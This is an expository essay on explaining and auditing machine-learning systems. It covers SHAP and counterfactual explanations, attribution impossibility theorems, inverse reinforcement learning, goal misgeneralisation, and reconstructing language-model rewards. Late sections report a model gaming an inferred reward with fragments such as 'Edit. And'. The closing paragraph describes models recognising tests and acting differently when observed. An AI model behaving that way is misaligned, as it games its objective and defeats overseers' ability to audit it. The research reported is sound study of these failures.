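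Under the peaked rule, the five baseline scores average 0.26. An applicant who earns 35 scores 0.4, so her SHAP value for income is 0.4 − 0.26 = +0.14. Her score would fall to 0.3 if she earned 40, so the positive value does not mean that earning more would raise her score.

The proof that only one set of scores qualifies also depends on how the analyst defines *v*(*S*). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey by Sarpong and Commey, describes two common definitions, which agree only when the inputs are statistically independent. The conditional version averages over people who resemble the applicant in the details revealed so far. If income and postcode are correlated, it can give postcode a large score even if the model ignores it. The marginal version combines the applicant's details with other people's without regard to how those details are related, so it may run the model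 on combinations that never occur. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but the software usually computes the marginal one.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should report theirs. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So an organisation that tried several methods could often find one that ranked its preferred input first.

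### Changing the facts

A counterfactual explanation gives no scores, but states that a system returned a result because some inputs had certain values, and that it would have returned a different result if those values alone had been different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person with an income of £30,000 who was refused a loan but would have received one with an income of £45,000. To produce such an explanation, a program searches for the smallest change to the inputs that gives the desired outcome.

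If the lender accepts scores of at least 0.45, the peaked rule rejects the applicant who earns 35. The nearest income that would have been accepted is 32.5. The advice to earn less is strange but correct, and it shows that the system marks people down for earning more. Anyone with access to the system can verify it with one query.

A counterfactual gives little information beyond the two points it compares. Wachter and colleagues stress that it describes how a decision depends on outside facts, not the system's internal logic. Many counterfactuals are usually true of the same decision, and which one counts as closest depends on how the programmer measures distance, for instance whether £5,000 of income is a bigger change than a new address. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several, chosen partly by what those people can change, which leaves the organisation a good deal of discretion.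 A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that an extra £6,000 a year would have been enough to get the loan, without mentioning that moving two streets would also have been enough.

The statement also concerns the model's inputs, with everything else held constant. In practice, taking a better-paid job might shorten the applicant's time with her current employer, which the system might count against her.

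### A theorem about attribution

The SHAP results for the two income rules are small examples of a general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that attributions from a broad class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be no better than guessing for inferring how a model would respond if one input changed.

The class consists of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions for a case *x* always sum to *f*(*x*) minus the average of *f* over the baseline, which can be one reference input or a set of training examples. Linearity concerns models with no interactions, whose output is a sum of one function per input, *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … A linear method gives each input in such a model the attribution it would receive if its own function were the entire model.

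The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. If the question is how the score behaves for incomes between 33 and 37, a single baseline applicant with an income of 40 is typically enough. The theorem also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to follow any pattern of interest inside that range and to continue in straight segments outside it. Moderately sized neural networks can do this.

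The user then has to choose between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the case, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income", after seeing only the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues measure success in the worst case. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first description, that the user correctly settles on it. Sensitivity is the same for the second. A perfect method would score 1 on both. The theorem states that

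specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which someone who tossed a coin and ignored the attribution would also achieve.

The proof works because an attribution depends on how the model treats people far from the applicant. Someone designing a counterexample can choose any behaviour near the applicant, then adjust the model elsewhere until the baseline average produces any attribution they want. Three income rules illustrate this. In each, the five baseline scores average 0.26 and an income of 35 scores 0.4, so every complete method attributes +0.14 to income.

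| Rule | Scores at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | Attribution at 35 | Effect of earning slightly more | Nearest income that scores 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at 30 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | +0.14 | score falls | 32.5 |
| Peak at 40 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 | +0.14 | score rises | 37.5 |
| Plateau from 30 to 40 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | +0.14 | no change | none |

A user who sees +0.14 and guesses "rises" 70% of the time will be right 70% of the time about the second rule and 30% of the time about the first. No strategy does better, because the attribution is the same for both rules. The attribution can also change when nothing about the applicant or the treatment of people like her has changed. If the lender changed the first rule so that people earning 10 scored 0.8, the baseline average would rise to 0.4 and her attribution would drop from +0.14 to 0.

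A worst-case theorem does not establish how often such models arise. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this using a simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution at *x* = 1 differs from the sign of the slope there in at least a quarter of the curves.

The researchers then ran experiments on five tabular datasets, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and shellfish, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and sampled 20 test cases. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its full range in either direction and recorded the network's output. This showed them whether raising the input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions.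 SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME, which are not complete and linear, did much better on some of the tables, but every method was near chance on images. The networks were small and the questions concerned one input at a time, so the results do not rule out better performance in other settings. They do suggest that the theorem matters in practice and not only in contrived examples.

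Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials whose researchers drew this kind of inference. They took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The theorem implies that the Shapley values alone could not support that conclusion, though it does not prove the conclusion false.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. Under the rising rule, the attribution for income is 0.01 × (income − 30). An applicant who earns 40 receives +0.1, and dividing that by 10, her distance from the average of 30, gives the correct slope of 0.01. For an applicant who earns exactly the average, the attribution and the distance are both 0, so dividing them cannot recover the slope. In both cases the user has to know in advance that the rule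 is linear, and the attribution cannot confirm it.

Questions about very small changes also have a reliable answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always identifies whether a sufficiently small change in an input matters. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even this test because they depend on distant baseline cases. The gradient can also fail for larger changes, as in the example of the score with a ceiling.

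Despite the theorem, the attributions can still be correct accounts of the difference from the baseline. The +0.14 is exactly how far the applicant's score is above the average. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result for the marginal version of SHAP. They expect a similar result for the conditional version but have not proved it.

They advise defining the question and then querying the model. Someone who wants to know whether the applicant who earns 35 would gain from a pay rise can enter incomes of 34 and 36 under the peaked rule and see that the score falls from 0.42 to 0.38. To test whether an input matters within some range, they propose trying random values in that range and checking whether the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount. This test never gives a false positive, and the chance that it misses a real effect shrinks with every query, provided that the output cannot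 change arbitrarily steeply. However, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten pixels where an X-ray might carry a watermark, they calculate that roughly 20,000 queries would detect an effect of the size they specify more than 90% of the time.

An auditor with black-box access could make that many queries, but a refused applicant usually cannot make any. She has to rely on the explanation the lender chose to send, and if it consists of SHAP scores, the theorem implies that she cannot tell from them what to change.

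### A dispute about Shapley scores

Another criticism concerns what the scores mean for the decision at hand and does not involve predicting the effect of changes. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define relevance logically. They look for sets of inputs whose values guarantee the model's output whatever the other inputs are, and which lose that guarantee if any input is dropped. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. They found models in which irrelevant inputs had Shapley scores above zero and relevant inputs had scores of exactly zero. They computed these scores exactly, so approximation did not cause the fault. The SHAP software, which does approximate, almost never ranked the inputs in the same order as the exact calculation.

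*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with only two yes-or-no inputs. Restated for the lender, the inputs are whether an applicant has a guarantor and whether she owns her home. Anyone with a guarantor scores 1, whether or not she owns her home. Without a guarantor, homeowners score 1.5 and everyone else scores −0.5. The applicant has a guarantor and owns her home. Her guarantor alone is enough to fix her score at 1, so owning her home is irrelevant to it.

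If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 0.75. There are two orders in which to reveal her details:

- With the guarantor first, the expected score rises from 0.75 to 1, and the home then adds nothing.
- With the home first, the expected score rises from 0.75 to 1.25, and the guarantor then lowers it to 1.

The guarantor's average contribution is (0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0, and the home's is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. SHAP therefore gives the guarantor input no credit, although it determined the score, and gives all the credit to the home input, which made no difference. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that this misleads people because the method's advocates have promised that an input with no influence on the prediction will score zero.

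In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the critics narrow their objection to the choice of *v*(*S*) and argue that Shapley values would be sound with a different one. Létoffé and colleagues base the replacement on the logical definition of relevance. In a simple version, *v*(*S*) is 1 if the inputs in *S* guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. The guarantor then scores 1 and the home scores 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts a replacement of this general kind and places few restrictions on the models it covers. Such scores may take a lot of computation, since someone has to check what the model does for every value of the inputs outside *S*.

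The original SHAP scores can be defended as correct answers to a different question. Owning a home does raise an applicant's expected score when nobody knows about the guarantor, and SHAP includes that case in its average. Sarpong and Commey similarly think that when methods disagree, asking which one is correct is usually a badly posed question. This seems right mathematically, but an applicant who asks why she got her score normally wants to know what settled it, and for her the original SHAP scores are misleading.

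### Whether a faithful explanation must be the model itself

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation separate from the model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched everything the model computed, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who cannot tell whether her case is in that 10% has little reason to trust the explanation.

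Rudin adds that a surrogate can agree with nearly every output and still use different inputs, such as race when the original model uses age and criminal history. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Other explanations leave out so much that they explain very little. For one photograph of a dog, the heat map of pixels supporting "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". The maps showed which parts of the image the network relied on, but not how it used them.

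Rudin's opponents accept much of her premise but disagree about what follows from it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. But an explanation can be partial without being false. The statement "Raising her income from 35 to 36 would lower her score by 0.02" is entirely accurate about the peaked rule, though it describes very little of it. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, propose judging an explanation by how accurately it captures what the model learned and by its relevance to a particular audience. A doctor diagnosing one patient and an engineer checking a classifier for racial discrimination need different facts about a model, and neither needs a complete description of it.

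This reply works for questions that are defined in advance and can be checked against the model. It is weaker when the question is whether the model uses anything improper, because a true partial explanation showing that postcode affected a score cannot rule out other factors. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for regulators and courts, who may need to exclude a hidden factor, and for global surrogates, which people read as descriptions of the whole rule.

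Rudin proposes using models that people can read from the start. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, structured inputs, as credit records do. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms she tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%, and interpreting the results helped her team find errors in the data. Murdoch and colleagues are more cautious, and warn that simple models can lose accuracy on complex problems such as image analysis.

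### Building the explanation into the computation

In 2026, researchers tried to keep the flexibility of neural networks while making the explanation part of the calculation. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, describe networks that first produce a coefficient for each input and then use those coefficients to compute the output:

output = *a* + π₁(*x*)*z*₁ + π₂(*x*)*z*₂ + …

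Here *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are inputs a person can understand, such as pixels, and a neural network calculates the coefficients π(*x*) separately for each case. The list of contributions is faithful in a strong sense, because the model adds them up to get its output.

This does not guarantee an informative explanation. Lobet and Chiaromonte tested their networks on artificial images of shapes, where they knew which pixels mattered. One version classified the images accurately, but its coefficients picked out the relevant pixels hardly better than chance. The network made its decision early and spread the result over coefficients that looked random. Versions whose design preserved the layout of the image did much better.

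Even exact contributions don't always show how the score would change if an input changed. The peaked rule fits this form, with a coefficient that multiplies income. At an income of 35, the coefficient is about 0.0114 and the contribution is 0.4. The coefficient is positive, yet earning more would lower the score, because at 40 the coefficient drops to 0.0075 and the contribution to 0.3. The explanation reports the model's calculation for one income, so finding the result for another means running the model again. The network that sets the coefficients is also no easier to read than before, and Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that their design moves the black box into the coefficients.

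In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens, the words and word fragments from which language models learn. They then inserted a layer of these concepts just before the model's output. The score for each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from this layer, so users can see how much each concept added. They can also strengthen or weaken a concept to check whether it steers the output.

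The concept layer takes up only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the performance penalty did not grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved.

The exactness applies only to the last step. A large network still turns the text into concept scores, and the sum does not explain why a concept scored highly. Part of each prediction also passes through components without a human label. For the labelled concepts, the explanation depends on whether the label describes what the model has learned to detect. Lobet and Chiaromonte regard such labels as a weakness of concept-based models in general, because people have to judge what a learned feature means. If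 a lender's system built this way listed "unstable employment" as the largest contribution to a refusal, the figure would be correct, but someone would still have to check whether that concept had come to stand for living in certain postcodes.

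## Inferring an objective from behaviour

An auditor who could query the hypothetical lender's system on every possible application would know the learned rule exactly, without needing attribution scores. She would still have to infer the objective behind that rule from the decisions.

### The same refusals from different costs

Suppose the lender has relaxed its cut-off, and the auditor finds that it now refuses every applicant whose chance of default exceeds 20%. She has worked out these chances accurately from repayment records. She sees the lender's decisions but not its scores.

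A lender with an accurate model would refuse applicants whose chance of default is above 0.2 if it counted a default as four times as costly as turning away a customer who would have repaid. If turning away such a customer costs 1 and a default costs 4, accepting an applicant whose chance of default is *p* costs 4*p* on average, and refusing her costs 1 − *p*. Refusing costs less when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.2.

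Suppose a lender considers the two mistakes equally bad, and so refuses only people whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, but its model overstates the odds of default fourfold. The odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so a true chance of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The model turns these into odds of 1, a predicted chance of 50%. This lender therefore also refuses everyone whose true chance is above 20%.

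| True chance of default | Average cost of accepting, if a default costs 4 | Average cost of refusing | Chance predicted by the model that overstates the odds | Decision of both lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 41% | accept |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | borderline |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 57% | refuse |

A lender would make these refusals whenever its cost ratio multiplied by its model's overstatement of the odds of default equals four. Even a lender that thought losing a good customer was twice as bad as a default would make them if its model overstated those odds eightfold.

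The difference matters to an applicant with a 25% chance of default. Correcting the lender's model would get her the loan if the model is wrong, but if the lender is cautious, she can only dispute its priorities.

Seeing the scores would help the auditor, because she could check whether people scored at 50% default only 20% of the time. But an engineer can overstate the risk in this way on purpose, by counting each default four times in the log loss. If a share *q* of similar borrowers default, this weighted loss is lowest when the predicted odds are 4*q*/(1 − *q*). With a 50% cut-off, the resulting model carries out the cautious policy exactly. A faulty database query that returned every default record four times would produce the same model by accident. The auditor could therefore read every weight in the model without learning whether the lender meant to be cautious.

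### Policies, planners and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's objective from its actions. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which engineers choose the reward and training produces the behaviour.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every situation. A reward function, *R*, gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, is the process, including any errors and biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that the planner, given that reward function, would produce exactly that behaviour.

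For the lender, the policy π is the list of refusals and acceptances, the costs of the two mistakes make up the reward *R*, and the prediction model is part of the planner *p*. The auditor's task is difficult because she has to work out both *p* and *R* from observing π.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never settle what a system optimised. They were writing about attempts to learn human preferences, which are hard to infer because people depart from rationality in systematic ways. However, their proof covers any policy, and it holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly.

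The proof constructs three compatible pairs from the policy itself:

1. A greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Define a reward *R*π that is 1 for the action the policy takes in each situation and 0 for every other action. The greedy planner then always takes the policy's action.
2. A reversed planner takes the action with the lowest reward. Give it the negated reward, −*R*π, which is −1 for the policy's action and 0 for the others. The lowest number belongs to the policy's action, so the reversed planner takes it too.
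3. An indifferent planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. Give it a reward of 0 for everything, and it still outputs π.

For the applicant with a 25% chance of default, the three pairs look like this:

| Planner | Reward for refusing | Reward for accepting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | refuses |
| Reversed | −1 | 0 | refuses |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | refuses |

On these accounts, the lender consistently achieves its objective, consistently fails to achieve it, or has no objective. The indifferent planner ignores its reward, so it can be paired with any reward function, even one that counts the letters in applicants' surnames. Every objective is therefore compatible with the lender's behaviour.

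### Why simplicity does not help

Most people would dismiss the reversed and indifferent planners as contrived. Scientists often avoid contrived hypotheses by preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that preference would rule out these planners. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

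A short program can produce the policy π from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the three contrived pairs can be built from π with a few extra instructions, so these pairs are about as simple as an explanation of the behaviour can be. A search for the simplest explanation would tend to find them first.

The true pair is probably more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, affect how much people will pay for goods. A realistic account of a shopper would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which they give reasons for but do not prove.

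A further result does not need the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the true planner and the true reward gives a new pair that produces the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. So we cannot use a preference for simplicity to distinguish an objective from its opposite.

These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair had the shortest description, but choosing that language would require already knowing the pair.

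Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably distinguish the two lenders. An accurate model with four-to-one costs seems simpler because it involves no mistake, but the auditor would prefer that explanation even if the lender's model were faulty. The simplest explanation, the greedy planner with its matching reward, is just that the lender refuses these people because it values refusing them, which is as empty as citing "efficiency" alone.

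Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's motives. For example, an auditor may assume that a lender would rather be repaid than not, which is sensible but does not come from the list of refusals.

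The theorem is less troubling for simple software than for people. If the lender's engineers can show that their program compares two expected costs and that its predictions are accurate, the planner is known and the cost ratio follows from the 20% cut-off. The theorem is more troubling for systems that learned to plan during training, because nobody wrote their planners down.

### Different rewards, identical behaviour

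Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the planner. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an agent that always acts optimally. Multiplying all its rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which actions are optimal. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for reaching four different states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Auditors needn't worry about this ambiguity. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour in any environment, because every action is then equally good.

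Potential shaping is another change of reward that leaves behaviour alone, but it can alter how an objective reads. It applies to systems that make a series of decisions and give less weight to later rewards, multiplying them by a discount γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Then replace the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a* with

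*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Over a long sequence of moves, the amount added on arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only the number for the starting state remains, and the agent's choices cannot affect it, so the ranking of plans does not change.

For the system that adjusts credit limits to raise each month's profit, with γ = 0.9, let Φ be 0 for an account in good standing and −100 for one in arrears. The new reward is 90 lower when a customer falls into arrears, 10 higher for each further month in arrears, and 100 higher when the customer recovers. If a customer falls into arrears and recovers a month later, the discounted changes sum to −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0. If the customer never recovers, they sum to −90 + 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.9), which is also 0.

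The first reward function counts only profit, while the second looks like that of a lender that cares about keeping its customers out of debt. Both produce the same credit limits for every customer, so an organisation could present the more flattering one as its system's objective and no record of the system's decisions would contradict it.

### When the ambiguity matters

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which rewards remain possible given different kinds of data. A reward is partially identifiable when the data rule out some candidates but leave more than one. They consider this ambiguity harmless if every remaining candidate would lead to the same result for the intended use. For example, someone who wants only to reproduce an optimal agent's behaviour in the same environment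 can use any reward that has the same optimal policies.

The ambiguity becomes serious when conditions change. Suppose a lender accepts a group of borrowers, 90% of whom repay. Its reward might be +10 for a repaid loan and −40 for a default, which averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Or it might be +5 for every loan made, whether or not it is repaid. If refusing earns 0, lending is the better choice under both rewards. Then a recession reduces the repayment rate to 70%. The first reward now averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the lender should stop lending to the group. Under the second, lending still earns 5, so the lender should continue.

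Other pairs of numbers that average 5 before the recession can have any average during it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the inferred reward may be essentially unconstrained wherever the chances of different outcomes change. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself, as they naturally do in lending.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a small change in conditions can cause a large error in the inferred objective. For the standard planners, any change in the probabilities of outcomes, or in nearly all environments any change in the discount, allows a reward that fits the observed behaviour to be as far from the true one as their measure of distance permits. This is a worst case, and a typical error could be much smaller. It still matters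 to auditors, who usually want to know the objective in order to predict what a system will do in new conditions.

### A known planner and varied environments

Knowing the planner greatly narrows the candidate objectives, but the observer has to be right about it. Skalse and Abate examine how much error the usual assumptions about the planner tolerate, and the assumption of perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. A common alternative is to assume a Boltzmann-rational planner, which takes better actions more often than worse ones. An observer who assumes this can misjudge how often the agent errs and still recover the correct ranking of policies, but other mistakes about the planner can make that ranking wrong.

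Human impatience is a realistic source of such mistakes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. The person divides rewards one step away by 2 and rewards two steps away by 3, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting that fits human behaviour fairly well. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. An observer who assumed consistent planning might conclude that this person likes paying for gym memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents who discount in such ways, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot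 recover enough about the reward to identify the right optimal policy.

Watching the agent in several environments can also help identify its reward. Amin and Singh prove that if an agent is optimal and the observer can choose how its actions lead to outcomes, a small number of well-chosen environments identifies any non-constant reward, apart from its units. In the recession example, watching the lender before and during the downturn would distinguish the two rewards.

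Observing the system in more environments does not necessarily help when the planner is unknown. Suppose the auditor submits applications with a guarantee that halves the lender's loss in a default. The cautious lender now counts a default as twice as bad as a lost customer, so its cut-off rises to 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. The lender with the faulty model now counts a default as half as bad as a lost customer, so it refuses when its predicted odds of default exceed 2. Its predicted odds are four times the true odds, so it refuses when the true odds exceed 0.5, which is also a chance of about 33%. Any other change to the size of the loss would also leave the two cut-offs equal.

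### When the reward is known but the aim differs

Training records can directly show the reward a system was trained to optimise, so there is no need to infer it. But the system may have learned a different goal, as in Hubinger and colleagues' thought experiment about red doors. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this.

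Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

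Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues an aim other than the one its reward expressed. The reward was correctly specified, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so no one could tell from the reward or the agent's behaviour in training which goal it had learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralisation.

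A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), indicates how little the coin mattered. A similarly trained agent collected it in 59.13% of the altered levels, while a comparison agent that ignored the coin collected it 55.50% of the time by running into it. The small difference could have come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive rather than from any attempt to collect the coin.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. These remedies work when someone has thought of the alternative aim, and real tasks may contain many that nobody has considered.

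Even after the test, "go right" is an inference from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues point out that the agent could have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level, though the results of their further experiments favoured "go right". They also found that the part of the agent that chose moves had learned a direction as a stand-in for the coin, while the part that estimated future reward had learned a location. Such a system may therefore not have just one goal.

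The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain the problem, but researchers have since begun to predict which aims will emerge. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents learned one target, and others learned two in sequence. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

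The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, and agents were still somewhat drawn to features of the first target after training on the second. Brown and Young then built a simple model of how each stage of training shifts an agent's preferences. The model used the same 57 adjustable numbers for all the agents and predicted their choices from descriptions of their training. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also made good predictions about agents trained in two.

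This suggests that training records can help an investigator infer a system's aim, but that she needs the whole history. If larger systems behave similarly, a file containing only the most recent reward function would omit earlier training that still affects decisions. The evidence comes from small networks in one kind of maze, with one run for each training history. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the effects of order are still poorly understood.

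### Auditing the objective of a language model

The same question arises on a larger scale with language models. Developers commonly train them with a reward model, a second network that scores their responses. Outsiders rarely see this network, but several groups have tried to reconstruct the reward from the language models' responses.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) designed a Bayesian method that returns a range of plausible rewards, each with a probability. They first trained small and medium-sized models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. This gave them a known target to check against, as in experiments that plant objectives in models. They then gave the original and retrained versions of each model the same prompts and collected pairs of short continuations.

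The method represents each continuation as a list of numbers taken from the language model, φ, and assumes that its reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ. It treats the retrained model's continuation as the preferred one in each pair, and sets the probability of that preference at

1/(1 + exp[−α θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻)]),

where φ⁺ describes the retrained model's text, φ⁻ describes the original model's text, and α is a fixed constant. At first every weight in θ is probably near zero. The pairs arrive in five batches, and after each one the method narrows the range of plausible weights.

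The inferred reward was higher for the retrained model's continuation in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and in 77% for an eight-billion-parameter model. On a separate task, with helpfulness as the reward, the figure was about 73% for both models. Chance would be 50%, so the method recovered much of the target but far from all of it.

Bou and colleagues measured the remaining ambiguity by the log volume of the range of plausible weights, which fell from −196 with one round of inference to −897 with five. They regard this as strong evidence that the reward had become more identifiable. But the log volume adds up the narrowing of every weight, so a large total drop can come from a modest change in each. Accuracy on pairs hardly changed, at 76% with one round and 75% with five. The range also includes only weighted sums of the chosen features and depends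 on an assumed formula for preferences. If the true reward had another form, the range could narrow without getting closer to it.

The researchers found better support in a more practical test, in which they used the inferred reward to retrain the original model. With the reward from the first batch, the model learned to exploit it by producing fragments such as "Edit. And" to avoid toxic words. With rewards from later batches, it wrote fluently and became less toxic at about the same rate as a model trained on the true classifier. These later rewards were usable substitutes for the target, though several different rewards might have worked equally well.

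The method's uncertainty, measured as the spread of plausible rewards, also helped identify texts into which the researchers had inserted irrelevant keywords. It distinguished these texts from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a standard toxicity score. An auditor could use this uncertainty to tell where the inferred objective is unreliable.

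Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, also compare a model before and after training, and their mathematics shows why the earlier version is so useful. Developers often reward a model for good responses while penalising it for drifting too far from its starting point. If training finds the best possible balance, the reward for a response is

β ln(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for the prompt,

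where β is the strength of the penalty. If training triples the probability of one response and leaves another unchanged, the first must have earned β ln 3 more. The planner is known here, so the remaining ambiguity is mild.

Beigi and colleagues tested this with five known reward models. The reconstructed and true rewards ranked pairs of responses the same way in 84% to 88% of cases. They then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' responses to those of the originally trained models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A method that copied the behaviour without reconstructing a separate reward scored slightly higher in a comparison test, so matching behaviour is weak evidence that a reconstructed reward is right. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy, and say they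 need one that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact reward used in training.

Their method also breaks the reconstructed reward into readable features, to find any that reward padding or needless refusals. It needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour to identify these features, so it is less suited to faults that nobody has anticipated. Both this method and the Alignment Auditor require responses from the version of the model that existed before its final training, which a company may not release.

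*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) makes the inferred reward easier to read by restricting it to a few named features that a practitioner chooses beforehand. The paper does this to train models. In an audit, the restriction could obscure as much of the objective as it revealed. If an auditor of the lender left out postcode, the method would have to attribute postcode's influence to other features.

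All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being observed. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this assumption fails if a model can recognise a test and respond differently to it. A limited number of tests may then not be enough to identify the model's objective, even where inverse reinforcement learning would succeed with an agent that did not change its behaviour when observed.

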